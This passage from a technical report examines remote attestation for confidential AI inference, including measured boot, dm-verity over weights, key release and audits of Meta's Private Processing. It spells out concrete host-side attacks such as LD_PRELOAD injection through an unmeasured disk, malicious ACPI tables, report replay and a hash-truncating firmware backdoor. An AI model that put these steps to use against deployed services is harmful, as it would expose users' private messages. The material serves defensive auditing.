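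Some model files contain programs as well as numbers. PyTorch's older checkpoint format can run Python code when an engine opens it, and modelvet lists several flaws that let malicious checkpoints past the scanner Hugging Face relies on. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, cites research on malware hidden in the weights and assembled at run time. A matching root hash doesn't protect against either attack, because it only ensures that every server loads the same malicious file. The safetensors format avoids the checkpoint problem by storing only data. Schnabl and colleagues run the model in a sandbox, so code in its files can't interfere with the rest of the enclave or its earlier measurements.

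### Releasing keys for encrypted weights

To keep the weights from the machine's operator, a model owner can encrypt them and leave the key with a key management service (KMS). In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the guest gets the key only after attestation, like the disk key in SNPGuard, but the guest must supply evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS:

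| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner's account with the cloud that hosts the server | May have built-in support for checking attestation | An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own machine | A stolen cloud account can't change the policy | The owner has to build the attestation checks and secure a network connection |
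| Inside the confidential VM | The key never leaves protected memory | Keeping the key across restarts is difficult |

They add that the two highest security levels in RAND's guidance on protecting weights effectively require a KMS inside the confidential VM. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Key release protects the model's owner but gives users little evidence of which model they get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models, so the launch measurement can be the same whichever model the key unlocks. Whoever holds the key can encrypt a different model with it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious workload image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't stop.

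Modelwrap can combine encryption with a root hash that users can check. It builds the hash tree first and encrypts the result with AES-XTS. If the host alters the encrypted data, the guest decrypts it to garbage, which fails the dm-verity check.

### What a hash of private weights proves

Outsiders can't recalculate a hash of private weights, but by comparing hashes they can tell whether two servers, or one server on two different days, use the same files. The hash doesn't show how large or capable the model is, who trained it, or whether the advertised name is accurate.

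It becomes more informative when someone with access connects it to a test result. Schnabl and colleagues do this in three stages:

1. An enclave hashes the weights, runs an auditor's test on the model and signs a statement containing the hash and the score. The statement goes into a transparency log.
2. Another enclave, which serves users, fetches the statement and hashes the weights that the provider loads. If the hashes differ, it stops.
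3. For each reply, this enclave signs a statement that links the weights, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The user then knows that the reply came from the audited weights without seeing them. If the provider wants to serve a quantised version, a separate enclave can make it and sign a statement linking its hash to the original's. Schnabl and colleagues argue that an audit of the quantised model then counts as a valid approximation for the original. But the statement proves only where the smaller model came from, and their MMLU scores suggest that quantisation can change the results.

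Users of the leading closed models don't yet get such a hash. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer attested inference through their model APIs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so they can be attributed to specific weights.

### Auditing a model without receiving its weights

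Auditors sometimes need to look inside a model, but developers are reluctant to hand over the weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a demonstration by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on Tinfoil's platform. The auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and both verify the software in the confidential VM before it runs. The auditor receives only the agreed results.

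Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with roughly 750 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's intermediate values as each layer runs. Confidential mode made this 33 to 38% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma break the overhead down, and give separate figures for GLM-5.1 in two of the three configurations:

| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
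| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

CUDA Graphs let the CPU start a whole recorded sequence of GPU operations with one instruction. The Python code in vllm-lens can't run while the GPU replays that sequence, so vllm-lens turns CUDA Graphs off. The CPU then has to issue hundreds of instructions for each token, and confidential mode adds overhead to each exchange. The percentages don't include the larger slowdown from inspection itself. Within confidential mode, the run took 4.4 times as long with vllm-lens as with ordinary vLLM. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning CUDA Graphs off only for the layers under inspection.

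GLM-5.1's weights are public, as Fixstars' *Optimizing Inference Performance for the Open-Weight LLM GLM-5.1* (2026) notes, so the demonstration tested the method and its speed without putting a secret at risk. Two months later, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used secret weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes outside evaluators testing a Gemini Flash Lite model in Google's Confidential Space. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used GPT-2, whose weights are public.

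The Gemini pilot ran sets of test prompts, which reveal much less about the weights than the intermediate values that vllm-lens copies out. An auditor who collected enough of those values might be able to reconstruct part of the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives auditors analytical signals but not the parameters, and a controlled exit that limits how much information leaves the confidential VM.

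## Reference values and tests of coverage

If somebody swaps the example server's weights and puts the new root hash on the kernel command line, the launch measurement changes. The verifier can detect the change but can't tell from it whether the new software is acceptable. It needs a reference value for that, and somebody has to establish which software produces that value.

### Where reference values come from

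| Source | What the verifier does | What it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Builds the software and calculates the measurement | Its own review of the code, and the compiler and other build tools |
| Public binary | Calculates the measurement from the published file | Whoever compiled the file |
| Attested build | Checks a signed statement from a TEE that compiled the source | The TEE's manufacturer and the build software inside it |
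| Vendor's signed list | Checks the signature and looks up the measurement | The vendor, and everyone who can use its signing key |
| Transparency log | Checks that the measurement is in a public record | That somebody examines the entries and that everyone sees the same log |
| Cloud provider's word | Accepts the answer of the provider's own checking service | The provider |

AWS makes the first method possible for its SEV-SNP firmware by publishing its changes to edk2 and building the result with Nix, which fixes every build input by its hash. A customer can run the same build, then give the binary and the number of virtual processors to sev-snp-measure. Imamura points out that the second method works even for closed software, as long as the binary is public. With the third method, which *Kettle* (2026) develops, the verifier doesn't have to repeat the build.

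Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes a "launch endorsement" that Google signs for each firmware release. It lists one SEV-SNP measurement per processor count and one TDX measurement per memory size. Intel's design leaves the contents of the memory description out of MRTD, but Google's list treats that page as measured. Customers can download the firmware binary by its hash, but not its source. deeglaze, the signing tool's main author, writes in *gce-tcb-verifier* that the original plan was to sign offline in a secure room, which colleagues vetoed as too slow. Google instead keeps the root key in a cloud hardware security module and signs with software keys that it replaces at almost every release. The signature shows that Google's release process approved the firmware, but not what the firmware does.

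A signed list also has to be complete. According to Red Hat's *Provide reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation*, the build pipeline for its sandboxed containers did not publish a hash for the initrd. Red Hat marked the work to provide these measurements as done for release 1.12.

A transparency log is usually a hash tree like the one dm-verity builds over a disk, except that it keeps growing. The operator can't alter or delete an old entry without changing the root hash, but could still show one history to a victim and another to everyone else. Shiina and colleagues explain that detecting this requires independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. Some systems run the log inside a TEE instead, so that the operator can't show different histories.

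A public log of measurements makes it harder to attack one user secretly. If the user's software rejects every measurement that isn't in the log, a provider who builds a special image to record that user's prompts has to publish its hash. But the hash of a backdoored image can be logged like any other, so somebody still has to notice the entry and find out what image it represents.

With the last method, the provider supplies the machine and also verifies its attestation report. Google Cloud's attestation service keeps its own reference values and policies. Microsoft runs its equivalent in an SGX enclave, and customers can obtain the enclave's measurement. But the code is closed, so customers can compare the measurement only with a value from Microsoft.

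Nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the processor's microcode or security firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems, because the verifier already trusts the manufacturer to sign the report. This code is also the same for all users of the hardware, so a service's operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

### When nobody can reproduce the build

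Suppose a provider publishes its source code and a launch measurement, and an auditor compiles the code and gets a different measurement. The cause could be a timestamp in the binary or a backdoor, and the auditor can't tell which by comparing the two hashes. The auditor can still use the provider's measurement to check that two servers run the same image, but not to check that the image was built from the published code.

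Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE projects from cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source software. They tried to rebuild the 27 that published both source code and something to compare the result with:

| Stage | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Examined | 115 |
| Published both source code and a reference measurement or binary | 27 |
| Compiled | 25 |
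| Gave the expected measurement using public instructions | 7 |
| Gave it after help from the developers | 3 |

The other 91% were not reproducible, mostly because they lacked source code or a reference. When a rebuild gave the wrong measurement, the known causes were often mundane. Microsoft's CCF framework gave the right measurement only when the researchers built it in the directory /_w/CCF, a detail they learned from its developers. Enclave versions of nginx and MongoDB generated a new certificate during each build and included it in the measured image. Secret Network signed its SGX enclave with an undisclosed key, so outsiders could not reproduce it.

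The sample provides little direct evidence about AI services, since 95 of the projects used SGX and about a quarter were academic. Only four SEV-SNP projects published both source and a reference, but the researchers reproduced all four without help. This contradicts one developer's claim that confidential VMs contain too much software for anyone to guarantee reproducibility. On TDX, the researchers matched Secret Network's MRTD and one runtime register but not the other three, so a deployer has to test every register that the verifier will check.

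Reproducibility depends partly on the build tool. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, which make developers name the exact version of each dependency, were reproducible, compared with 5% of those with no stated build system. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes the usual build process for Nitro Enclaves as generally not reproducible, but obtains matching values for PCR0 to PCR2 by pinning every dependency to a hash. Making builds reproducible also takes modest effort. One developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed had assigned an employee to the work for five or six weeks. Still, only one of the twelve interviewees called reproducibility a priority.

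### What customers could check on public clouds

Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025, on the assumption that the customer doesn't trust the cloud provider. For each service they asked three groups of questions:

- **Identity.** Can the owner distinguish their own machine from an impostor?
- **Measurements.** What does the evidence cover, who collects it, and can the customer reproduce the values?
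- **Trusted computing base.** Which components can the customer verify or choose, and which do they have to take on trust?

| Service | What the customer could reproduce | What prevented a full check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, SEV-SNP | The launch measurement, from open firmware | The measurement leaves out the operating system. A closed AWS tool also modifies the disk image, and customers can't export the result. |
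| Azure, SEV-SNP | Nothing in the launch measurement | Closed firmware, including Microsoft software inside the guest |
| Azure, containers on SEV-SNP | The hash of the container policy | A closed guest image has to enforce the policy |
| Google, SEV-SNP | Nothing in the launch measurement | Closed firmware, and no measurement of the operating system |
| Google, TDX | Entries for the operating system, if the firmware recorded them honestly | Closed firmware makes those entries |

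None of the five services removed the need to trust the provider. Even so, an intruder who controls a host but not the provider's firmware releases can't start altered firmware without changing the measurement. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that having to trust the provider makes the services, strictly speaking, superfluous.

In *Securing Confidential VMs in Public Clouds*, Asadujjaman, Pontes and colleagues found much the same in earlier tests of TDX machines from Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, some still in preview. None offered open firmware or reproducible measurements. Even rebuilding Intel's TDX module required a build date, a build number and an update version that customers couldn't obtain.

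AWS has since added a way to check the operating system. In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced attestation for ordinary rented machines. It uses machine images with a published hash, and a virtual TPM called NitroTPM. The hash covers the whole image, including the applications, according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*. A Nix-based builder can make such images reproducible bit for bit, as *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes. But AWS's hypervisor signs the evidence, which is why Eisoldt and colleagues left NitroTPM out of their study. The new feature therefore wouldn't satisfy their threat model.

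### Provider software inside the guest

Azure places its own software inside the confidential VM. In *OpenHCL*, Oo calls it a paravisor, which is firmware that runs in the guest at a higher privilege level than the operating system. It emulates devices and provides the virtual TPM, so Windows and older versions of Linux can run without being modified for confidential computing. Slides from FOSDEM (2026) place the virtual TPM at SEV-SNP's level 0 and the customer's operating system at level 2.

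The processor protects the paravisor from the host, but the customer's operating system has no protection from the paravisor. A malicious paravisor could read every prompt or record false hashes in the virtual TPM. According to Microsoft's documentation, the hardware report contains the paravisor's measurement and the virtual TPM's public key. While the paravisor's code is closed, that measurement only identifies a Microsoft build and doesn't let customers check what the code does.

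Microsoft has published the source code of a paravisor called OpenHCL. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reported at its release that Azure already used it, but Eisoldt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the services they studied did not. Either way, publishing the source isn't enough. The documentation for Constellation, an Edgeless product, says that users must keep trusting Azure's closed firmware until Microsoft provides reproducible builds based on OpenHCL.

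### Updates and signing keys

Suppose a service accepts two firmware releases, three kernels and five models, and runs on machines with four different processor counts. Each model has its own root hash on the command line. An SEV-SNP launch measurement combines all of these, so the verifier needs 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 120 reference values. On TDX, a verifier who replays the event log can approve each item separately, and so needs only 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 values, plus those that describe the machine. Approving items separately also permits combinations the deployer never tested.

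The alternative is to accept anything signed with a particular key. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes both kinds of rule:

| Rule | Registers checked | After an update | Old versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact hash | PCR4 for the boot binary, PCR12 for added command-line text | The verifier needs a new value | Fail once the verifier removes their values |
| Signer | PCR7 for the Secure Boot settings, with the deployer's certificate as the only one allowed | The rule stays the same | Pass until the deployer replaces the certificate |

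The signer rule, which accepts any version the deployer has signed, suits a deployer protecting its own keys from the host. Users learn much less from it about what happens to their prompts, because the deployer can sign a version that logs them. Requiring every signed version to appear in a transparency log partly addresses this, since the deployer can still add a version without users' approval, but the addition will be recorded.

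Each of Google's launch endorsements for firmware contains a security version number, so a verifier can accept any Google-signed firmware whose number is above a chosen minimum.

### Changing one input at a time

Documentation often leaves it unclear whether a platform covers a given part, but a deployer can find out by experiment:

1. Launch the server twice without changing anything, and save all the evidence each time: the processor's report, runtime registers, event logs and GPU report. Some fields, such as the nonce, will differ anyway. On Google Cloud, even the launch measurement may differ, because every new machine gets the latest firmware.
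2. Make one small, harmless change, such as adding a word to the system prompt. Leave every expected hash as it was.
3. Launch the server again and confirm that it uses the changed part. Otherwise an unchanged report means nothing.
4. Compare the evidence with the first two launches and record the result.
5. Undo the change and check that the original values return.

| Result | Meaning | Next step |
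| --- | --- | --- |
| The report changes | The platform measures or records the part | Check that the verifier rejects the new value |
| The guest refuses to start, or to read the part | Some code in the guest checks it | Remove that check and confirm that the report changes |
| Neither | A gap | Add a check, or treat the part as under the host's control |

To test the weights, the tester changes one byte of them on the disk. The server may boot normally and fail only when the engine reads that block, so the test has to load the whole model. The tester then restores the byte and edits the initrd to skip dm-verity. If the launch measurement changes, it covers the weights indirectly. If the measurement stays the same, a host could remove the dm-verity check in the same way.

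Eisoldt and colleagues saw the third result on AWS. When they changed a machine's Secure Boot settings, the launch measurement did not change, because the firmware loads those settings after the measurement is complete.

A change in the report helps only if the verifier checks the field that changed. AWS's tool for calculating reference values originally left out PCR12. GitHub Advisory Database's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025) explains that, with Secure Boot off, an administrator of the customer's account could add a kernel command line option that disabled the disk check. This changed PCR12 but not PCR4, and a policy built from the tool's output didn't include PCR12. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added it. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their prototype, which collects only the processor's report and so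 misses applications that an operating system records in a virtual TPM.

The tester should also try removing each part, and separately replacing it with an older signed version, since a check may detect an altered file but accept a missing or outdated one. Inputs such as ACPI tables come from the host, so testing them requires a machine whose hypervisor the tester controls. Experiments can't cover every possible change, so someone still has to read the code that makes the checks.

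### Coverage of the example server

The table compares three setups of the example server. The first is a standard SEV-SNP machine that measures only its firmware. The second is a TDX machine that records its boot in runtime registers but has an unprotected disk. The third is an SEV-SNP machine with measured direct boot, which stores its software, weights and system prompt on dm-verity disks and includes the disks' root hashes on the command line.

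| Part | SEV-SNP, firmware only | TDX, recorded boot | SEV-SNP, direct boot and verified disks | Code that enforces the third setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guest firmware | Direct | Direct | Direct | None needed |
| Kernel | Uncovered | Register | Indirect | Guest firmware |
| Initrd | Uncovered | Register | Indirect | Guest firmware |
| Command line | Uncovered | Register | Indirect | Guest firmware |
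| Root filesystem | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel, after the initrd sets up dm-verity |
| Container | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel |
| Serving engine | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel |
| GPU firmware | Direct, in the GPU's report | Direct, in the GPU's report | Direct, in the GPU's report | The guest's program for checking the GPU |
| GPU driver | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel |
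| GPU kernels | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel for stored files, serving engine for any it compiles |
| Weights | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel |
| System prompt | Uncovered | Uncovered | Indirect | Kernel |

In the first two setups, the GPU's report is of limited use, because it reaches the verifier through guest software that nobody has identified.

In the third setup, seven parts depend on the kernel's disk checks, which a script in the initrd switches on. A mistake in that script, such as continuing with an ordinary disk when dm-verity fails, would leave all seven uncovered while the launch measurement still matched its reference value. The ACPI tables, which neither SEV-SNP setup measures, also put the same seven parts at risk unless the kernel restricts what the tables' bytecode can access.

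## How deployed AI inference services are measured

Meta's Private Processing resembles the third setup of the example server, an SEV-SNP machine that boots a measured kernel directly and checks what it loads afterwards. The service lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their end-to-end encrypted messages, which Meta promises it can't read. Two security companies audited it before launch. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). NCC Group reported 21, none rated above medium, in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

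### What Private Processing hashes

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper whose third version came out in October 2026, describes two main kinds of confidential VM. An orchestrator receives the user's request, and predictors run the models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A predictor starts as follows:

1. AMD's secure processor calculates a launch measurement that covers the guest firmware, kernel, initrd and command line. The firmware is a reduced version of Google's stage0, which Meta modified to use QEMU's table of hashes.
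2. The initrd checks the root filesystem against a SHA-256 hash stored in the initrd.
3. The guest compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they don't match. Meta writes the permitted VBIOS versions into this check, so a genuine but outdated version fails.
4. A loader in the root filesystem checks the container's hash against a manifest and a signed log entry, then starts the container. Loading a different version requires a restart.

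The launch measurement doesn't cover the container, because Meta wants to update the container separately from the base image. Instead, a program called the attestation agent bundles the log entries for everything the guest has loaded. It puts a hash of the bundle and a hash of the connection's public key into the report's 64 free bytes. A verifier can trust the bundle because the launch measurement indirectly covers the agent.

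This works only while the agent stays in control. When Meta was still planning the containers, Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious container could break out into the guest and request reports with a false list. They recommended that the guest refuse any container without a valid log entry, so that researchers would at least have a chance to find the malicious one. Meta's loader now checks for this entry.

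The WhatsApp app verifies the orchestrator, which verifies the predictors. Users who turn on a reporting feature can export the attestation evidence for every confidential VM that handled their data.

To stop the host from setting its clock back, the guest gets an authenticated time from the network at boot and then relies on an SEV-SNP counter that the hypervisor can't influence.

The measured software sends some data out by design. It exports log lines, but only those that match a list built into the image. If the user allows web searches, the model can also write up to five queries per prompt, each of at most 100 characters. These queries leave the confidential VM in plain text and go through Meta's servers to a search company.

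### What outsiders can inspect

Cloudflare keeps the public log of Private Processing's artifacts. Meta divides them into those that eligible researchers can examine and those that it keeps private:

| Artifact | Hash in the log | Can researchers examine it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VM images, containers and other binaries | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of revoked artifacts | Yes | Yes |
| Identities of authorised processors | Yes | Yes |
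| Model weights | Yes | No |
| System prompts | Yes | No |

In 2025, Meta planned to show the private artifacts to contracted reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement. Other researchers can see when the hash of the weights changes, but nothing more. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested leaving copies with a third party, which could later prove what the service had run.

The way Meta calculates these hashes leaves another gap. It hashes the contents of each file, puts the results in order of filename, and hashes them together. The filenames don't enter the calculation. For two files, with H again meaning SHA-256:

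```
digest = H( H(contents of file 1) ‖ H(contents of file 2) )
```

Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompt files:

| Contents | Filename in the approved version | Filename in the altered version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LONG PROMPT | summarize_long_conversations.json | ignored.json |
| SHORT PROMPT | summarize_short_conversations.json | summarize_long_conversations.json |

Both versions have the same digest, but the altered one makes the service use the short prompt for long conversations. An insider could similarly hide a file among the weights and later rename it so that the guest loads it. Meta replied that private artifacts can't contain code that the guest would execute. That addresses the most serious version of the attack, but an insider could still substitute one prompt or set of weights for another. The audit's summary lists this problem as resolved, but its detailed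 review of the fixes lists it as unresolved.

The log also offers weaker evidence than its name suggests. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it is a simple list, not a hash tree. Cloudflare signs and numbers each entry but doesn't link it to the previous one. Hess and colleagues explain that two readers would have to compare every entry to find out whether Cloudflare had shown them different histories. Meta told Hess's team that a future version would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically.

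Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the original client accepted log entries of any age, so an attacker could keep using an old image with known flaws. Meta first added a 90-day limit for all artifacts. VM images now expire within weeks and models within months, and Meta can revoke either before then. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after a day.

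### The Trail of Bits findings

Six consultants examined the source code and running machines in February 2025. By the time of the final report in August, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. The eight that remained were of low or informational severity. These were the high-severity issues:

| Problem | What an attacker could do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports contained no client nonce | Reuse a stolen key and its report indefinitely | Fixed |
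| The client trusted the firmware's own version numbers | Present outdated firmware as current | Fixed |
| The client accepted any genuine AMD processor | Use a signing key extracted from a chip elsewhere | Partly fixed |
| The host supplied environment variables | Run code in the guest | Fixed |
| The host supplied ACPI tables | Write to the guest's memory | Fixed |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the images | Hide a backdoor in a published image | Partly fixed |
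| The client didn't check which log an entry came from | Use an image from an unmonitored test log | Fixed |
| The guest didn't check the GPU's report | Substitute a device that records data | Fixed |

### Environment variables from an unmeasured disk

The host gave each guest a small disk with configuration files, certificates and log entries. The launch measurement didn't cover this disk, and nothing validated its contents as a whole. One of its files, tw_start_main, set environment variables for a service that the guest started with root privileges. An attacker who controlled the host could use it like this:

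1. Write a malicious program library and name it evil.json.
2. Put it in the disk's directory for log entries. The guest's setup script copied every file there whose name ended in .json.
3. Add a line to tw_start_main that sets LD_PRELOAD to the location of evil.json.
4. Start the guest. Linux loads the library into the service, and the library replaces the main server with a version that sends out users' messages.

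The launch measurement still matched its reference value, so phones would have connected as usual.

NCC Group's auditors examined the same file but rated the problem low. They warned that someone could change the network addresses and port numbers in it without detection. Trail of Bits rated the problem high because the file could also contain variables that Meta had never intended to set. The difference in ratings shows why a review has to consider every value a file could contain, not just the usual ones.

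Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended including the complete configuration in the attestation. Meta objected that the values describe internal infrastructure that changes quickly, and chose to validate them instead. The guest now accepts only a fixed list of variable names. Each value can contain at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. As with dstack's encrypted variables, the host can still change the values of permitted variables, but here only within those limits.

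### Three accounts of the ACPI fix

The auditors also tried a simple version of the BadAML attack. They wrote an ACPI table for a fake device whose start-up routine stores the value DEADBEEF at a chosen memory address. They passed the table to QEMU with a single option and then found the value at that address inside the guest.

The auditors recommended a virtual TPM that would record the ACPI tables. Meta instead replaced its OVMF firmware with a modified stage0. Hess and colleagues write that the launch measurement includes an expected digest of the tables, which stage0 compares with the tables from QEMU. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a Trail of Bits blog post about the same audit, describes a bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures and says that any tampering changes the attestation measurement. The October 2026 white paper mentions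 only that "checks against ACPI table corruption" were added, and doesn't list the tables among the things the launch measurement covers.

These descriptions have different consequences:

| Check | What happens if the host alters a table |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison with a measured digest | The guest rejects the table. The launch measurement changes only if the host also replaces the expected digest. |
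| Signature | The guest rejects the table, but would accept any other table with a valid signature, including an old one. |
| Checksum against accidental corruption | The host recalculates the checksum, and the guest accepts the table. |

The fix review is probably right, because it is the most specific account and is based on Meta's code changes. Meta may simply count the expected digest as part of the firmware. A researcher can settle this by examining the published firmware.

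The researcher should also check which tables the comparison covers. The fix review mentions a digest only for secondary tables (SSDTs), the kind the auditors injected, but the main table (the DSDT) contains bytecode too. Meta keeps the original tables and the QEMU command that generates them, and the auditors recommended publishing both.

### Replayed reports and processors from elsewhere

At the time of the audit, Private Processing bound each attestation report to a public key but not to a nonce from the client. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers without access to the production machines might exploit this:

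1. They buy an ordinary AMD server and boot the genuine Private Processing image on it.
2. They attack its memory with special hardware, which is easier on a machine of their own, and extract the private key.
3. They install an intermediary in Meta's network that presents the key and its genuine report to WhatsApp users.
4. The intermediary reads each request, forwards it to the real service and returns the answer.

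Meta now includes a random value from the client's side of the TLS handshake in every report.

Meta's client also accepted the firmware versions stated in the report, which compromised firmware can falsify. AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key contains version numbers too, and old firmware can't sign with the key for a newer version. A verifier that sets minimum versions therefore has to check that the report and certificate agree. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that this check was missing, and Meta's client now performs it.

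A nonce doesn't help if an attacker has the chip's signing key, because the attacker can then sign a fresh report with any contents. Hess and colleagues point out that keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online. The client couldn't tell such a processor from one of Meta's, so Meta began publishing a hash of the certificate for each authorised processor.

The auditors considered this only a partial fix. Meta enrols a processor by recording its identity when it first sees the machine, which doesn't prove where the processor came from or that nobody has tampered with it. The published list does let outsiders look for processors whose keys have leaked. Meta plans to add cryptographic evidence about the host in a later design.

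### A backdoor that testing would miss

Before the audit, Meta's developers compiled the OVMF firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who slips an altered version into a legitimate release. The altered firmware would compare only the first 4 of the 32 bytes in each file's hash with QEMU's table.

The new launch measurement goes into the public log like any other. Researchers who boot the image see nothing unusual, and if they corrupt the kernel as a test, the firmware almost certainly rejects it. But the developer can keep changing a malicious initrd until its hash starts with the right 4 bytes, which takes about four billion attempts on average and is feasible on ordinary computers. The developer can then boot the malicious initrd with a launch measurement that researchers have already examined.

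Finding such a change in compiled firmware is much harder than finding it in source code. Meta responded with automated builds and lists of approved dependencies, and rebuilt the predictor around vLLM, an open-source serving engine. These measures make it harder for one employee to add a backdoor unnoticed, but outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete images and compare them with the log. In October 2026, Meta still offered researchers access only to binaries.

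### Checks that didn't stop the service

Private Processing originally switched the GPU to confidential mode but never requested the GPU's attestation report. A malicious device could have impersonated an H100 in that mode, recorded the data and passed it to a real GPU with protection turned off. Meta added NVIDIA's verification software, and the main service now starts only after verification succeeds.

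A second check ran but did not prevent the main server from starting when it failed. One systemd service in the guest compared the guest's private artifacts with their log entries, and another ran the main server. When the auditors altered an artifact, the first service reported an error and failed. The main server started anyway, because the configuration specified the order of the two services without making the second depend on the first. A deployer who had tested only with correct files would have seen the comparison succeed every time. Trail of Bits says that tests with deliberately wrong inputs could have caught many of the audit's findings.

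Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the guest also activated any network card the hypervisor attached, although the service didn't need one. A compromised program in the guest could have used the card to send data out, and the host could have attacked the card's driver. Meta added rules that prevent the guest from creating these network interfaces. The auditors also noted that an overlay filesystem, which places a layer of changes over another filesystem, covered the whole root filesystem. Meta accepted this as a low risk.

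### Apple and Google

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's own server processors measure the operating system and other software on the whole machine, so the system doesn't depend on confidential VMs. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in Apple's public log. Apple publishes the production software images, source code for some security-critical components, and a research environment for running the images on a Mac.

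Apple's research environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can study the serving software without obtaining the production weights. Apple both operates the service and makes the hardware that signs the evidence. Meta's users can at least rely on AMD, a separate company, to vouch for the processor.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on phones and other devices. The models run on Google's own AI chips, while SEV-SNP protects parts of the service that run on ordinary processors. At launch, Google relied on its servers to accept only signed and authorised software. These signatures, like Google's firmware endorsements, don't show what the software does. Outsiders can't check Gemini's weights either, because Google keeps them secret.

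NCC Group also reviewed Google's system, but the review excluded the SEV-SNP platform, so it doesn't show whether Google's confidential VMs had problems like those at Meta, such as unmeasured ACPI tables.

### A daily registry of smaller services

Several smaller companies sell attested access to open models. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* runs a daily program that requests and checks their attestation evidence. A May 2026 snapshot covers 22 entries from NEAR AI, Tinfoil, Venice and RedPill, an API that offers models under Phala's name.

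| Result | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Passed every check required for that type of service | 1 |
| Returned evidence, but failed or lacked at least one required check | 10 |
| Gave no result for any check (Tinfoil's evidence format) | 4 |
| Model or attestation not found | 3 |
| Connection error or timeout | 4 |

One success in 22 makes the services look worse than the evidence justifies, because half the entries produced nothing to assess. The other 11 did much better on some checks than on others:

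| Check | Entries that passed, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| The evidence contains the client's nonce | 11 |
| The TDX report is valid | 11 |
| The report contains the service's key | 11 |
| The GPU passed attestation | 9 |
| The key matches the service's signing address | 7 |
| The evidence commits to the hash of the Compose file | 7 |
| The server behind the gateway passed attestation | 0 |

Only Venice's GLM-5 model received a full pass, even though it failed the last check in this table, which the registry apparently doesn't require for Venice. NEAR AI's four working entries failed only that check, and Venice gets GLM-5 from NEAR AI. The overall results therefore differ because of the scoring rules, not because Venice offers better protection.

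The GPU results may also be unreliable because the registry inherits a flaw from Phala's verification software, which reads signed statements from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying the signatures. Someone who could alter these statements could make a failed GPU check look successful.

The registry supplements the automated checks with audits of each service's software and update process. Tinfoil received a better verdict than RedPill in these audits, despite having no successful automated checks. The auditors found that Tinfoil's operator couldn't use the adjustable settings in the attested configuration to reach users' prompts.

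The verdict on Venice depends partly on how a customer connects. Venice's published instructions for AI agents misname the encryption protocol, link to a missing page and leave out the standard verification steps. An agent that follows them accepts whatever key it first receives, so it gets little benefit from the attestation evidence.

### A substituted model and an operator login

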